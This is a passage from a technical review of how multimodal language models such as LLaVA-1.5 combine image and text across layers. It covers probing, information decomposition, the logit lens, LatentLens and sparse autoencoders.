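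A linear probe can also miss information that is there. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used hidden states to predict whether a model would solve a problem. In one reasoning model, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76.

### Dog breeds and a reworded question

The main probing study of LLaVA's layers is *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, by Zhuoran Yu and Yong Jae Lee. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs of dogs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and always asked the yes-or-no question of whether the image showed an animal. At each of the 32 layers, they trained a probe to name the breed from the hidden state of the last token, which is the answer position.

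The probes classify breeds because broad categories would be so easy to separate that a small change in the hidden states might not affect the probe. The correct answer was "yes" for every breed, so the model didn't need the breed to answer. The probes therefore track a detail of the image that happens to reach the answer position.

Yu and Lee then kept the probes fixed and tested them on new photographs with altered questions. They used only photographs for which the model answered both the original and the altered question as expected.

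| Change to the question | Example | Expected answer | Probe accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different wording | "show" becomes "feature" | Yes | Falls in the middle layers, then recovers |
| Different object | "animal" becomes "plane" | No | Falls and stays low |
| Different answer format | yes/no becomes 1/0 | 1 | Rises in layers 12 to 15, then falls |

Accuracy was fairly stable in layers 1 to 4 whatever the question, and the paper calls this stage visual grounding. In layers 5 to 13, accuracy became sensitive to wording. Changing the verb "show" to "feature" reduced it by about 40% at layer 13. From about layer 14, accuracy recovered for the reworded question but not for the question about a plane.

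The question about a plane changes both what the model has to look for and what it has to reply, so it can't show which change keeps accuracy low. Switching the answers from yes/no to 1/0 was meant to separate the two. With 1/0 answers, accuracy rose in layers 12 to 15, where Yu and Lee think the model reaches its decision, and fell again from layer 16 on, where they think it prepares the words of the reply.

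LLaVA-Next with Llama 3, which uses about four times as many image tokens, showed nearly the same pattern. In Qwen2-VL-7B the stages came in the same order but at different depths.

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Integration of the wording | 5–13 | 2–10 |
| Decision | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Output format | 16–32 | 21–28 |

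Preparing the output thus begins halfway through LLaVA-1.5 but not until three quarters of the way through Qwen2-VL. Yu and Lee attribute the difference to the underlying language model's architecture. That is plausible, but Qwen2-VL also has a different vision encoder and different training data, and comparing three models can't separate these causes.

The results are different when probes are trained to predict the answer itself. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) did this for questions about documents. At the last token, accuracy was often low in the early layers and then jumped at about the same layers for every task within a given model. Probes at the answer position can therefore detect an incidental property of the image at much earlier layers than they can predict the answer.

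### Fusion or changed coordinates

Yu and Lee interpret the drop in probe accuracy in layers 5 to 13 as a sign that the model is integrating the image with the question. But a probe can fail on a new wording even if the image information hasn't changed.

Suppose the hidden state at the answer position is simply the sum of a part *v* that comes from the image and a part *q* that comes from the question. A new wording replaces *q* with *q*′, and the score of each breed becomes

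$$s_n' = s_n + w_n \cdot (q' - q)$$

The added term is the same for every photograph but differs between breeds. If it adds 3 to the score of "beagle" and nothing to the other breeds' scores, the probe will misclassify many other dogs as beagles, although *v* still identifies each breed as well as before.

Training did not protect the probe against this. The question was always the same, so *q* was a constant that *b*ₙ could absorb, and nothing discouraged weights that react to wording. Yu and Lee used a single question so that the probe couldn't use the text to guess the breed. Assigning a dozen wordings at random would also have prevented that, while training the probe to ignore the wording.

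The more direct check is to train a new probe on the reworded question. If it worked as well as the old probe did on the original question, the breed would still be encoded, but in different coordinates. If it failed too, the breed would have become harder to read or disappeared. Yu and Lee don't report this check, but their results favour changed coordinates, because accuracy for reworded questions recovered in later layers. The answer position could in principle have collected the breed again from the image, but late layers of LLaVA-1.5 hardly use the image tokens.

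Other studies confirm that a prompt can change the directions in which hidden states encode a property, though not always enough to make a probe fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on text-only models to separate true from false statements. For factual statements, adding an instruction to judge correctness made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one without it. Yet differently worded instructions gave very similar directions, so the large effect of one verb in LLaVA is more surprising. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), further training rotated the direction for harmful requests by up to 35 degrees, and the original probe still worked about as well. A probe's loss of accuracy therefore doesn't measure how far the hidden states have moved.

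*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) studied such changes directly by fitting a transformation from a model's hidden states under one prompt to its states under another. In LLaVA, the fitted transformations carried over to paraphrases better in later layers, while earlier layers were more sensitive to exact wording. This agrees with the recovery Yu and Lee saw.

Their experiment does give fairly good evidence that the question's wording reaches the answer position starting at about layer 5 in LLaVA-1.5. At that point, image and question information are in the same hidden state, which is fusion in a weak sense. But the probe would fail in the same way if the model merely stored the two side by side, without using the question to select anything from the image. The stable results in layers 1 to 4 are also weaker evidence of perception than they seem, because accuracy was only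 starting to rise there and had little room to fall.

### What the image and the question each supply

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two inputs give about an outcome into four parts. It measures information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely answers.

Suppose a picture shows either a red or a blue cup, and the question is either "Is the cup red?" or "Is the cup blue?", with all four combinations equally likely. Someone who sees only the picture or only the question can't tell whether the answer is yes or no. The picture and question together determine the answer, so the full bit of information about it comes from their combination and counts as synergy, *S*.

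Other questions give different results. For "What colour is the cup?", only the image supplies the bit, so the information is unique to the image (*U*ᵥ). If the question is randomly "Is ice cold?" or "Is ice hot?", only the text supplies it (*U*ₜ). If the question is "What colour is the red cup?" or "What colour is the blue cup?", and it always names the cup's actual colour, either input is enough, so the information is redundant (*R*).

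With *V* for the image, *T* for the text, *Y* for the answer and *I* for the information that one thing gives about another, the parts must satisfy

$$I(V,T;Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S$$
$$I(V;Y) = R + U_V, \qquad I(T;Y) = R + U_T$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the method needs one more rule. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, by Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, defines synergy as

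$$S = I(V,T;Y) - \min_{Q} I_Q(V,T;Y)$$

where *Q* ranges over all joint distributions that keep the relation between each single input and the answer as it is. In the example with the two questions about the cup, neither input is related to the answer by itself. One such distribution therefore makes the answer independent of both, the minimum is 0, and *S* is 1 bit.

### Two studies with late synergy

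Xiu and colleagues treated the image and text vectors at the input of the language model as the two sources, and the model's provisional answer at each layer as the outcome. They obtained this answer by applying the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities of the option letters. To see what the model would answer from one source alone, they replaced the other with random noise of similar size and spread.

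They ran this analysis on MMBench and on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, all four parts were close to zero in the early layers. Text-only information then rose to a high plateau, while synergy rose to a lower peak and declined. At the last layer, text-only information fell and synergy jumped. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a similar final jump, but InternVL3-2B lacked the drop in text-only information. They excluded the 7B and 8B versions of these two models because the logit lens gave no meaningful intermediate answers for them.

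*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with the two LLaVA-1.5 models on MMStar, whose questions are meant to be impossible to answer without the image, and on MMMU, which has college-level questions. Text-only information again grew in the middle layers, and synergy rose sharply towards the end. This final rise was larger on MMStar, where synergy could exceed text-only information, than on MMMU. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to the original benchmarks, but the two studies used nearly the same estimation method, so they could share an artefact.

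The amount of synergy in the final answer seems to reflect use of the image. Across 26 models, Xiu and colleagues found that models with more synergy lost more accuracy on MMBench when the image was removed (rank correlation 0.81). The correlation was only 0.40 on the medical questions. Both correlations concern synergy in the final answer, so they don't validate the layer at which synergy appears.

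### A study that finds almost no synergy

Wu and colleagues decomposed information in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on the same six types of GQA question that Zhang and colleagues used for knockout, and their results look like the opposite of the knockout results. Information unique to the image was highest in the first layers and then declined. Information unique to language dipped around layer 13, rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up roughly 82% of the total at the end. Synergy stayed small throughout. The paper reports it as below 2% in the final layer, but its table gives an average of about 6% for LLaVA-1.5.

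The two teams disagree largely because they define "language" differently. Xiu and colleagues use the text as it enters the model, while Wu and colleagues use the average hidden state of the question tokens at the layer being measured, which may already contain information from the image. Suppose the question is "Is the cup blue?" and its tokens have already taken in the fact that the cup is red. Their hidden states are then enough to answer the question without the image tokens. Xiu and colleagues' method still counts this information as synergy, because it took both the image and the text to produce it, but Wu and colleagues' method can count it as unique to language.

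A knockout experiment by Wu and colleagues casts doubt on their own interpretation of the late rise as visual evidence that the model has translated into language. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image in all 32 layers, which should leave little or no visual evidence in those tokens. If the language part consisted mainly of translated visual evidence, it should have fallen sharply. Instead, it rose in three of the six tasks, including by 7.7% for relations between two objects, and fell by at most 3.3% in the others.

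A simpler explanation is that the question narrows down the answer. If a test set has 64 equally likely answers, identifying one takes 6 bits. A question that ends in "wood or metal?" leaves two candidates and so supplies 5 of the 6 bits, or 83%, whatever the image shows. This would explain why the language share is so high, though not why it rises so late.

The absolute figures are also hard to believe. Even if 1,000 questions all had different answers, the answer would carry only about 10 bits, but the paper reports between 14 and 32 bits per task. It describes the outcome as a discrete answer in one place and as the model's score for the correct word in another. A continuous score has no such limit, but 20 bits would require predicting it almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues warn that the bit values are only proxies and that the shape of the curves is more reliable. The curves for the two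 LLaVA models agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, but they could also agree because the method distorted both in the same way.

### How late synergy fits with early transfer

The token-removal experiments showed that LLaVA-1.5's last layers hardly need the image tokens. The model must therefore obtain the relevant image information before the last layer, and the final jump in synergy must come mostly from information that the text positions already hold.

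The measure detects that information only once it affects the probabilities of the option letters. Suppose a question asks what a door is made of and the options are "A. wood" and "B. metal". By the middle layers, the answer position may already contain "metal", which it could only get by combining the picture with the question. But if the model hasn't yet matched "metal" to the letter B, the provisional answer shows no synergy. Synergy appears when the model makes this match, because the right letter depends on both the material in the picture and the order of the options in the text.

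A provisional answer that merely becomes more confident also raises the measure. In the example with the two questions about the cup, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, the synergy is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Synergy is 0.12 bits at *p* = 0.70 and 0.71 bits at *p* = 0.95. A last layer that raised the answer's probability from 70% to 95% would therefore increase synergy sixfold without adding any information about the cup.

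A cut-off in the method may exaggerate such jumps. When the option letters have a total probability below 0.3, both teams replace the model's answer with an even distribution, which contains no information. This prevents faint preferences from looking like confident ones, but an early layer can then score zero because it favours words other than A, B, C and D. Xiu and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4 made almost no difference to the final answers of four models, but they didn't report the same test for intermediate layers.

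None of this fully explains why text-only information falls at the last layer. That layer may weaken preferences that depend only on the text, such as a bias toward the first option. The logit lens may also be inaccurate at earlier layers, because it decodes their hidden states as if they already used the coordinates of the output. It failed in two of the six models, so this is a real possibility. The last layer may also combine image and text information already at the answer position, which would be late fusion without late transfer from the image.

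The training results are similarly ambiguous. Xiu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 and found that synergy stayed negligible while only the connector was being trained, then rose once the language model was trained on instructions. The language model may have learned to combine image and text during instruction training. Part of the rise may also come from learning to reply with a letter, because text-only information was low before this stage too, even though Vicuna, the language model, could already read questions.

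The size of the late rise depends on the question. Fang and colleagues also measured the synergy between video and sound in models that process both. For the same video and sound, late synergy was considerably smaller when the question asked which instrument was playing than when it asked whether a violin was playing the high pitch. They show this only as an illustration, but it suggests that late synergy isn't purely an effect of formatting.

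### What "late question focus" can mean

The usual account is that the late layers concentrate on the question and the answer. This can mean at least three things, and each needs a different test.

It can mean that the answer position takes information from the question tokens in the late layers. Knockout tests this by cutting the connection between them. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, cutting it was most harmful in the middle layers.

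It can also mean that the model relies on language alone and would give the same answer for a different picture. This is not generally true of LLaVA-1.5, although large values of text-only information seem to suggest it. The 7B model scores far lower on GQA without the image, even though its late layers hardly need the image tokens. Some models may come closer to relying on language alone. Fang and colleagues report that removing the image lowered the MMBench accuracy of Gemma-3-27B only from 84.1% to 83.2%. However, their scores without images are surprisingly high for every model. InternVL3-8B lost 13% of its score in their test, while Palacios and colleagues found that its predecessor InternVL2-8B lost 74% on the English version of the same benchmark.

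The remaining possibility is that the late layers turn a decision into the required words. Yu and Lee found that the hidden states depended on the answer format after layer 15, and Zhang and colleagues found that the answer formed around the middle of LLaVA-1.5-13B and was capitalized later. The final jump in synergy also fits this explanation, if that is when the model settles on an option letter. This explanation has the best support for short answers from LLaVA-1.5, where "answer formatting" describes the late layers better than "question focus".

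## When image tokens come to resemble words

The hidden states at the image positions also change from layer to layer, and in many models they come to resemble the words for what the image shows. For example, the token for a patch showing a bed may end up close to the model's vector for "bed". Researchers disagree about when this happens, with some finding it only in the last third of the layers and others at the first layer. Most, but not all, of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team compares the image tokens with.

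### Where information about an object sits

CLIP lets every patch exchange information with every other, so the information that a picture contains a bed could be anywhere in the image tokens. It could even be mainly in the few background patches with unusually large vectors, which researchers call register tokens.

Neo and colleagues tested this by overwriting image tokens at the input of LLaVA-1.5's language model. They selected 4,318 photographs in which an object covered about 2% to 4% of the image and the model no longer identified it once noise covered it. They then replaced chosen tokens with the average image token from 50,000 other photographs, which is closer to a normal input than a block of zeros. The model had to describe the image or say whether the object was there. On a separate set of 100 images, it answered open questions such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows the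 share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Ranked most important by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

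The information is therefore local, although it spills over into neighbouring patches, as one would expect after CLIP. The paper's headline figure, a loss of over 70%, comes from replacing both the object's tokens and their neighbours. In LLaVA-1.5, the loss exceeded 70% in two of the three tests, and in a second model, LLaVA-Phi, it exceeded 80% in all three.

### Reading words from image tokens

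The logit lens applies the model's output matrix *O* to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(O\,h_i^{\ell}\big)$$

*O* has one row for each vocabulary entry, and the entry whose row has the largest dot product with the hidden state gets the highest probability. Neo and colleagues applied *O* to the hidden states at LLaVA-1.5's image positions instead of the answer position.

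They were surprised that it worked, because LLaVA is trained to predict only the words of the answer. Yet in the later layers, many of the highest-scoring entries described the patch. On a patterned sweater, they included "swe", "cross" and "diam", which is probably the start of "diamond".

To measure this, the team used 170 photographs with large objects and counted how many of an object's tokens gave its category name. At the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% did. That layer was on average 25.7 out of 33, a total that seems to include the input. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%, and the best layer was on average 25.1 out of 29.

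The 23.7% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of how many tokens carry meaning. Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises it, but counting only the category name as correct lowers it. For example, if the labelled object is a person, a token that correctly gives "swe" for the sweater counts as a miss.

A word decoded from an image token also doesn't necessarily affect the answer. In a picture of apples, the logit lens decoded some background tokens as numbers, which may have been counts of the apples. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens. Neo and colleagues suggest that the language model may produce the numbers as a by-product.

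The image tokens also become easiest to read as words late, after LLaVA has already extracted most of the information it uses from them. In the *VisiPruner* experiments, discarding every image token from layer 26 onwards hardly changed the score on GQA. Naming objects depends somewhat more on the late layers. When Neo and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24, the model kept 82% of its performance. When they did the same in layers 21 to 31, it kept 89%.

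### A shared space for images and text

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed a general explanation for such results in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They argue that a language model processes different languages, computer code, sounds and images in one shared space, where words from its main language, usually English, serve as reference points.

For images, they took 1,000 photographs with captions and compared hidden states from the same layer. Their measure subtracts the similarity to other captions from the similarity to the right one:

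$$\cos\big(h^{\ell}_{\text{image}},\, h^{\ell}_{\text{own caption}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{\ell}_{\text{image}},\, h^{\ell}_{\text{other caption}}\big)$$

The difference was positive in LLaVA-7B and in Chameleon-7B, a model that integrates images and text more closely than LLaVA. A positive difference shows only that a photograph is closer to one caption than to the other, and it may still be far from both. In a second test, LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue and black images. In some intermediate layers, the logit lens gave the right colour word for more than 20% of the patches.

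The team also tested whether such words can influence the answer. They gave Chameleon an image with two colours and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced the hidden states of one colour with the output vector for a third colour's word minus that for the original colour's word. When asked which two colours the image contained, the model reliably named the new colour in place of the old one. The second colour is a check that inserting "green" doesn't just make the model say "green" about everything. The experiment shows that Chameleon can use a word's vector at an image position, but not that it normally stores colours in this form or that LLaVA would respond the same way.

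### Why the logit lens can miss early meaning

The output matrix is fitted to the last layer. Each layer adds its updates to the hidden state, so the final score of a word *w*, whose row in the output matrix is *o*, is (leaving out the normalisation step before the output)

$$o_w \cdot h_i^{L} = o_w \cdot h_i^{\ell} + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} o_w \cdot \big(a_i^{m} + f_i^{m}\big)$$

At layer ℓ, the logit lens computes only the first term on the right. Suppose an early layer stores "bed" along a direction perpendicular to the output vector for "bed", and later layers convert one into the other. The first term is then zero at the early layer, and the lens does not detect "bed" although the information is there. A late peak in the logit lens may therefore show when the image tokens acquire their meaning, or only when that meaning takes the form the output matrix uses.

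The output matrix has a second bias because it is trained to predict the next word rather than describe the current one. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) showed this with images of written text. For an image token that covered the word "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", apparently because "couch potato" is a common phrase.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues wanted a comparison that works equally well at every layer. Their method, LatentLens, starts by running about three million short captions through the language model and storing the hidden states of their words after eight different layers. After a few layers, the hidden state of "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" reflects the tower as well as the word. For each image token, the method then finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity:

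$$\underset{j,\,t,\,m}{\arg\max}\; \cos\big(h_i^{\ell},\, r_{j,t}^{m}\big)$$

Here *r* is the hidden state of word *t* in caption *j* after layer *m*. Layer *m* can differ from ℓ, so an image token from layer 2 can match a word from layer 16.

The team examined 15 models. They built nine by connecting one of three vision encoders to one of three language models and training only the connector. The other six were finished models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. For 100 patches at a time, they gave GPT-5 the image with the patch and its neighbours marked, along with the five best-matching words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible there, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. On 1,020 cases, GPT-5's labels matched those of human judges fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

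| Comparison | Interpretable image tokens, average over models and layers |
| --- | --- |
| Words in context (LatentLens) | 68% |
| Input word vectors | 32% |
| Output matrix (logit lens) | 24% |

In the nine models with a trained connector, the logit lens found fewer than 25% of image tokens interpretable in the early layers, and in most of the models this share rose steeply later. LatentLens found roughly the same share interpretable at every layer, starting at the input, mostly between 60% and 85%. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged between 55% and 62%. The late rise that Neo and colleagues saw therefore seems to come in large part from the logit lens.

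Lenient scoring alone can't produce 68%. Five words and generous criteria make lucky matches easy, but the other two methods were also allowed five candidates and still scored low in some models. The comparison does favour LatentLens somewhat, because its words come from descriptions of photographs. Even a poor match may be "wall" or "tree", which fits many pictures, while the logit lens draws on a vocabulary full of word fragments and punctuation. GPT-5 also received complete words from LatentLens but only vocabulary entries from the logit lens.

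More unexpectedly, image tokens at the input were usually closest to words from the language model's middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than its early layers. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they found it in all six finished models too. The layer numbers are approximate because no states were stored for layers between 8 and 16 or between 16 and 24.

This would make sense if the connector passes on information that CLIP has already processed. Palacios and colleagues connect the leap to their finding that image tokens, unlike text tokens, can skip the first six layers with little loss.

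In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added a correction. In three of the finished models, the share of interpretable tokens had dropped sharply at some layers. The cause was a few "hub" vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the image showed. The team removed the hubs by rescaling each dimension with separate means and spreads for image and text. The share then stayed between about 50% and 80% at all layers.

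Hubs might also exaggerate the Mid-Layer Leap. In the combination of Qwen2-7B with the vision encoder SigLIP, image tokens from every layer were closest to words from layer 16, a pattern that a few hubs in that layer could produce. But hubs can't explain most of the matches in models where the words fit the patches.

### Synthesising an image from a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, started from a word and searched for an image whose hidden states matched the word's at the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

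To represent a word such as "Jupiter", they gave it to the model as a user's message, recorded its hidden state at a chosen layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The result is a concept vector, which leaves out whatever all words have in common:

$$c^{\ell}_{w} = h^{\ell}_{w} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{u} h^{\ell}_{u}$$

For the image, they subtracted the average token of a plain grey picture from each image token. They then averaged the resulting tokens, giving more weight to patches similar to the concept and close to the centre.

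The software started with the grey picture and adjusted it over 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the picture's combined vector and the concept vector. Such a search can easily produce a pattern that looks like noise but has a high similarity in one model. To make this less likely, the team built the picture from layers of coarse and fine detail and added random shifts and noise at every step. They then showed the result to GPT-5, which was not used in the search, and asked what it was. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the concept vector must have contained information about what Jupiter looks like.

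The team tested over 100 concepts in 13 categories at seven layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, and about 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer.

These rates depend on a hint in the question, which named the category, as in "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?". Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. The hint helps most with the seasons, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and that result rests on only four images. The animals are better evidence because there are many possible answers, although the team tested only ten.

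Some of the synthesised images contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing. That also links image and text, but through reading, and the team didn't count these cases. GPT-5 could recognise many other images that most people would not.

Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 and partly recovered at layers 25 and 30 for a few categories. A recognisable image is evidence of alignment, but the search may fail to find a suitable image even if one exists, so the drop doesn't show that alignment disappears in the middle layers. In InternVL3-8B, which the team tested only with animals, recognition stayed high in the middle layers.

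A synthesised image also doesn't show that ordinary photographs resemble the word, because the search may end far from any real picture. The paper includes a small experiment on 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges. In Gemma 3's early and late layers, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were each more similar to photographs of their own fruit than to photographs of the other. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both vectors were more similar to random noise than to either fruit. So the likeness at early layers extends to real photographs, at least for these two fruits, and the lack of resemblance in the middle layers is probably not just due to a failure of the search.

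### Sparse autoencoders

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, also wanted to avoid the logit lens's bias but found alignment late. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state from a few entries of a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{k} z_k\, d_k$$

The vectors *d*ₖ are the dictionary's entries, called features, and *b* is a constant. For any one hidden state, nearly all the strengths *z*ₖ are zero. Researchers describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a feature might be described as "furniture" or "words about winter".

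The team used existing dictionaries for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model trained on text. They connected it to CLIP and trained only a linear connector, leaving both networks unchanged so that the dictionaries remained valid. They then measured three things at the image positions:

- the reconstruction error, which is high if the features of text cannot express the image token;
- the number of active features, which is high if the dictionary needs many entries to approximate the token;
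- how often GPT-4o judged that at least one of the three strongest features had a description that matched the image, after the team had removed features that are active too often to be informative.

The error and the number of active features fell, and matches with the image rose steeply, until all three settled at around layer 18 of 26, a relative depth of about 0.7. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's early layers.

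The model they studied is rather weak. It scored 39.6% on GQA, about the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B scores when given no image. But it does use the image, since it correctly answered 72.6% of POPE's questions about whether objects were present. Its late alignment may partly reflect a poor connector.

A more general problem is that each dictionary describes text at a single layer. If the image tokens at layer 2 resemble words from layer 12, as the Mid-Layer Leap predicts, the layer 2 dictionary may fit them badly, and the method would report misalignment. Venhoff and colleagues measured whether image tokens resemble text at the same layer, while Krojer and colleagues measured whether they resemble text at any layer.

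### Process, then retrieve

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) studied PaliGemma-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B. In their account, the early layers mainly process text and leave the image tokens almost unchanged, and the model retrieves the visual information near the end. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Process-then-Retrieve*, they report significant alignment between image and text "only in the final layers".

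In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, an image token's cosine similarity from one layer to the next stayed high up to layer 10, then declined, reaching about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. Even when neighbouring layers are very similar, small changes can add up over many layers. For example, if a vector of length 100 receives a perpendicular update of length 20 at each layer, neighbouring layers have a similarity of at least 0.98, but after ten layers the similarity to the original vector is only about 0.85.

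The team also copied hidden states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and measured the change in the model's output with the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Copying the image tokens gave 0.20, and copying the text tokens gave 34.23. Shanbhag and colleagues take this as proof that image tokens change little or not at all.

A simpler explanation is that replacing image tokens this late hardly matters, because few layers remain in which text positions could use them. The large effect for text is also unsurprising, since the text tokens include the position from which the model predicts its answer. When the team copied the early image tokens into the middle layers instead, the divergence rose to 0.89. This suggests that the image tokens do change in ways that matter, and that the middle layers use those changes.

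Their measurements show the image receiving more attention near the end, with a peak of 0.0013 per image token at layer 16. Across 1,024 image tokens, that would total 1.33, but attention weights can't add up to more than one. The shape of the curve may still be right, but the values are not reliable. The results also come from only 100 to 200 examples.

The same paper reports that image tokens are rich in meaning before the first layer. For a patch showing a dog's eye or a blueberry, the nearest image tokens at the language model's input came from visually related patches. For words, the nearest neighbours at that stage were mostly spelling variants. Shanbhag and colleagues cite LatentLens in support. Their late "alignment" therefore concerns when the model uses the image, and is compatible with image tokens having meaning from the start.

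*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) offers better evidence that the resemblance that appears in later layers matters. It compared tasks that a model can do from either an image or a text, and found that image tokens became aligned with the corresponding text tokens only towards the later layers. On average, copying image tokens from later layers back into earlier ones closed about a third of the performance gap between image and text. The later states were therefore more useful to the model than the early ones, even if the early ones were already interpretable.

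### Object directions without words

All these methods compare image tokens with text. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) examined the image tokens by themselves, using independent component analysis. Given a set of vectors, this method looks for directions such that the vectors' scores along each one are as statistically independent as possible of their scores along the others. It uses no labels, so the researchers have to work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

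The researchers ran 740 photographs, ten for each of 74 kinds of object, through LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with no accompanying question. At every layer, they extracted 740 directions and looked at the 100 image tokens that scored highest on each. If more than half of these tokens showed the same kind of object, they counted the direction as selective for objects.

Such directions were common in the early layers of all three models and became rarer towards the middle. In Gemma and LLaVA they became more common again in the deeper layers, but in Qwen they stayed rare, while directions that marked a position in the image became much more common. The models differ in how they divide up images, how they mark positions and how their language models were trained, so the comparison can't show which of these causes the difference.

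In LLaVA, object categories have their own directions long before the logit lens can read their names, and the later recovery is consistent with the layers where those names appear. The dip in Gemma may be related to the drop in recognition that Wybitul and colleagues found in the middle layers of the same model, although neither team tested this. Kitano and colleagues suggest that the model may still have the information during a dip, but spread over several directions in the middle layers, where a method that looks for single directions would miss it. They didn't test whether the model uses any of these directions.

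### How much of the dispute is about definitions

The main results on the timing of alignment use four different comparisons.

| Meaning of "aligned" | Study | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output matrix gives a matching word | Neo and colleagues | Best at about layer 26 of 33 in LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Similar to text from any layer | Krojer and colleagues | From the input in 15 models |
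| Similar to text from the same layer, after subtracting averages | Wybitul and colleagues | From layer 1 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, for some concepts |
| Features of text from the same layer can express it | Venhoff and colleagues | About layer 18 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B with CLIP |

The first two results are compatible. An image token can first resemble the language model's middle-layer representation of the word "bed" and only later move towards the output vector for "bed". Krojer and colleagues observed both patterns in the same models.

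The last two are harder to reconcile, because both compare image and text at the same layer. Part of the answer is probably that Wybitul and colleagues subtract averages. Suppose every image token contains a part that all images share, every text token contains a part that all texts share, and both also contain the meaning "bed":

$$v = c_{\text{img}} + s_{\text{bed}}, \qquad t = c_{\text{text}} + s_{\text{bed}}$$

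An image token and a text token can have the same meaning while each also contains a part shared by all tokens of its type. If each shared part has length 3, the meaning has length 1, and all three directions are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the two tokens is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, so image and text look almost unrelated. Subtracting each type's average removes the shared parts and raises the similarity to 1.

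A nearest-word search would also find "bed" without subtracting anything, because "bed" scores 0.1 and an unrelated word scores 0. But a dictionary made for text would rebuild the image token poorly, because the part that all images share makes up nine tenths of the token's squared length. The same token would therefore count as aligned by the first method and misaligned by the second.

This can't fully explain Venhoff and colleagues' results, because their third measure also rises late, even though it excludes the reconstruction error and features that are active for many images. The two models also differ in training. Gemma 3's language model learned from images, which may have brought its early layers closer to the vision encoder's output, while Gemma 2 was kept frozen after training on text. To separate these explanations, researchers could apply both methods to the same model and subtract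 the average image token before using the dictionaries.

The definitions also leave open which kind of likeness the model needs. Using information imbalance, Palacios and colleagues found that image and caption prompts become most alike in the middle layers, but they measured this at the answer position. For the image tokens themselves, the skipping experiments suggest that LLaVA can use the connector's output almost as it is, while the gain from copying later states back suggests that some models would do better with more refined tokens. Neither result shows that resembling words makes a token useful. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how their interpretations relate to the model's behaviour, and propose comparing how interpretable and uninterpretable image tokens affect performance.

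## Objects, attributes and non-spatial relations

In a photograph of a man holding a pole beside a green tree, the tree is an object, green is an attribute of the tree, and holding is a relation between the man and the pole. Holding is non-spatial because it describes an interaction, not where the two things are. Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects, attributes and relations, contains many examples of each.

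Objects, attributes and relations might become aligned with language at different depths. In a recent study, objects became readable first, then attributes, then relations, in all five models of the main comparison. But much of this order may come from how the study scores a concept, and other methods give different orders.

### Reading one hidden state in isolation

The logit lens ignores what later layers would add to a hidden state. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, let the later layers run, but on a single position. Starting from the hidden state of an image token after some layer, each later layer *m* updates it as follows:

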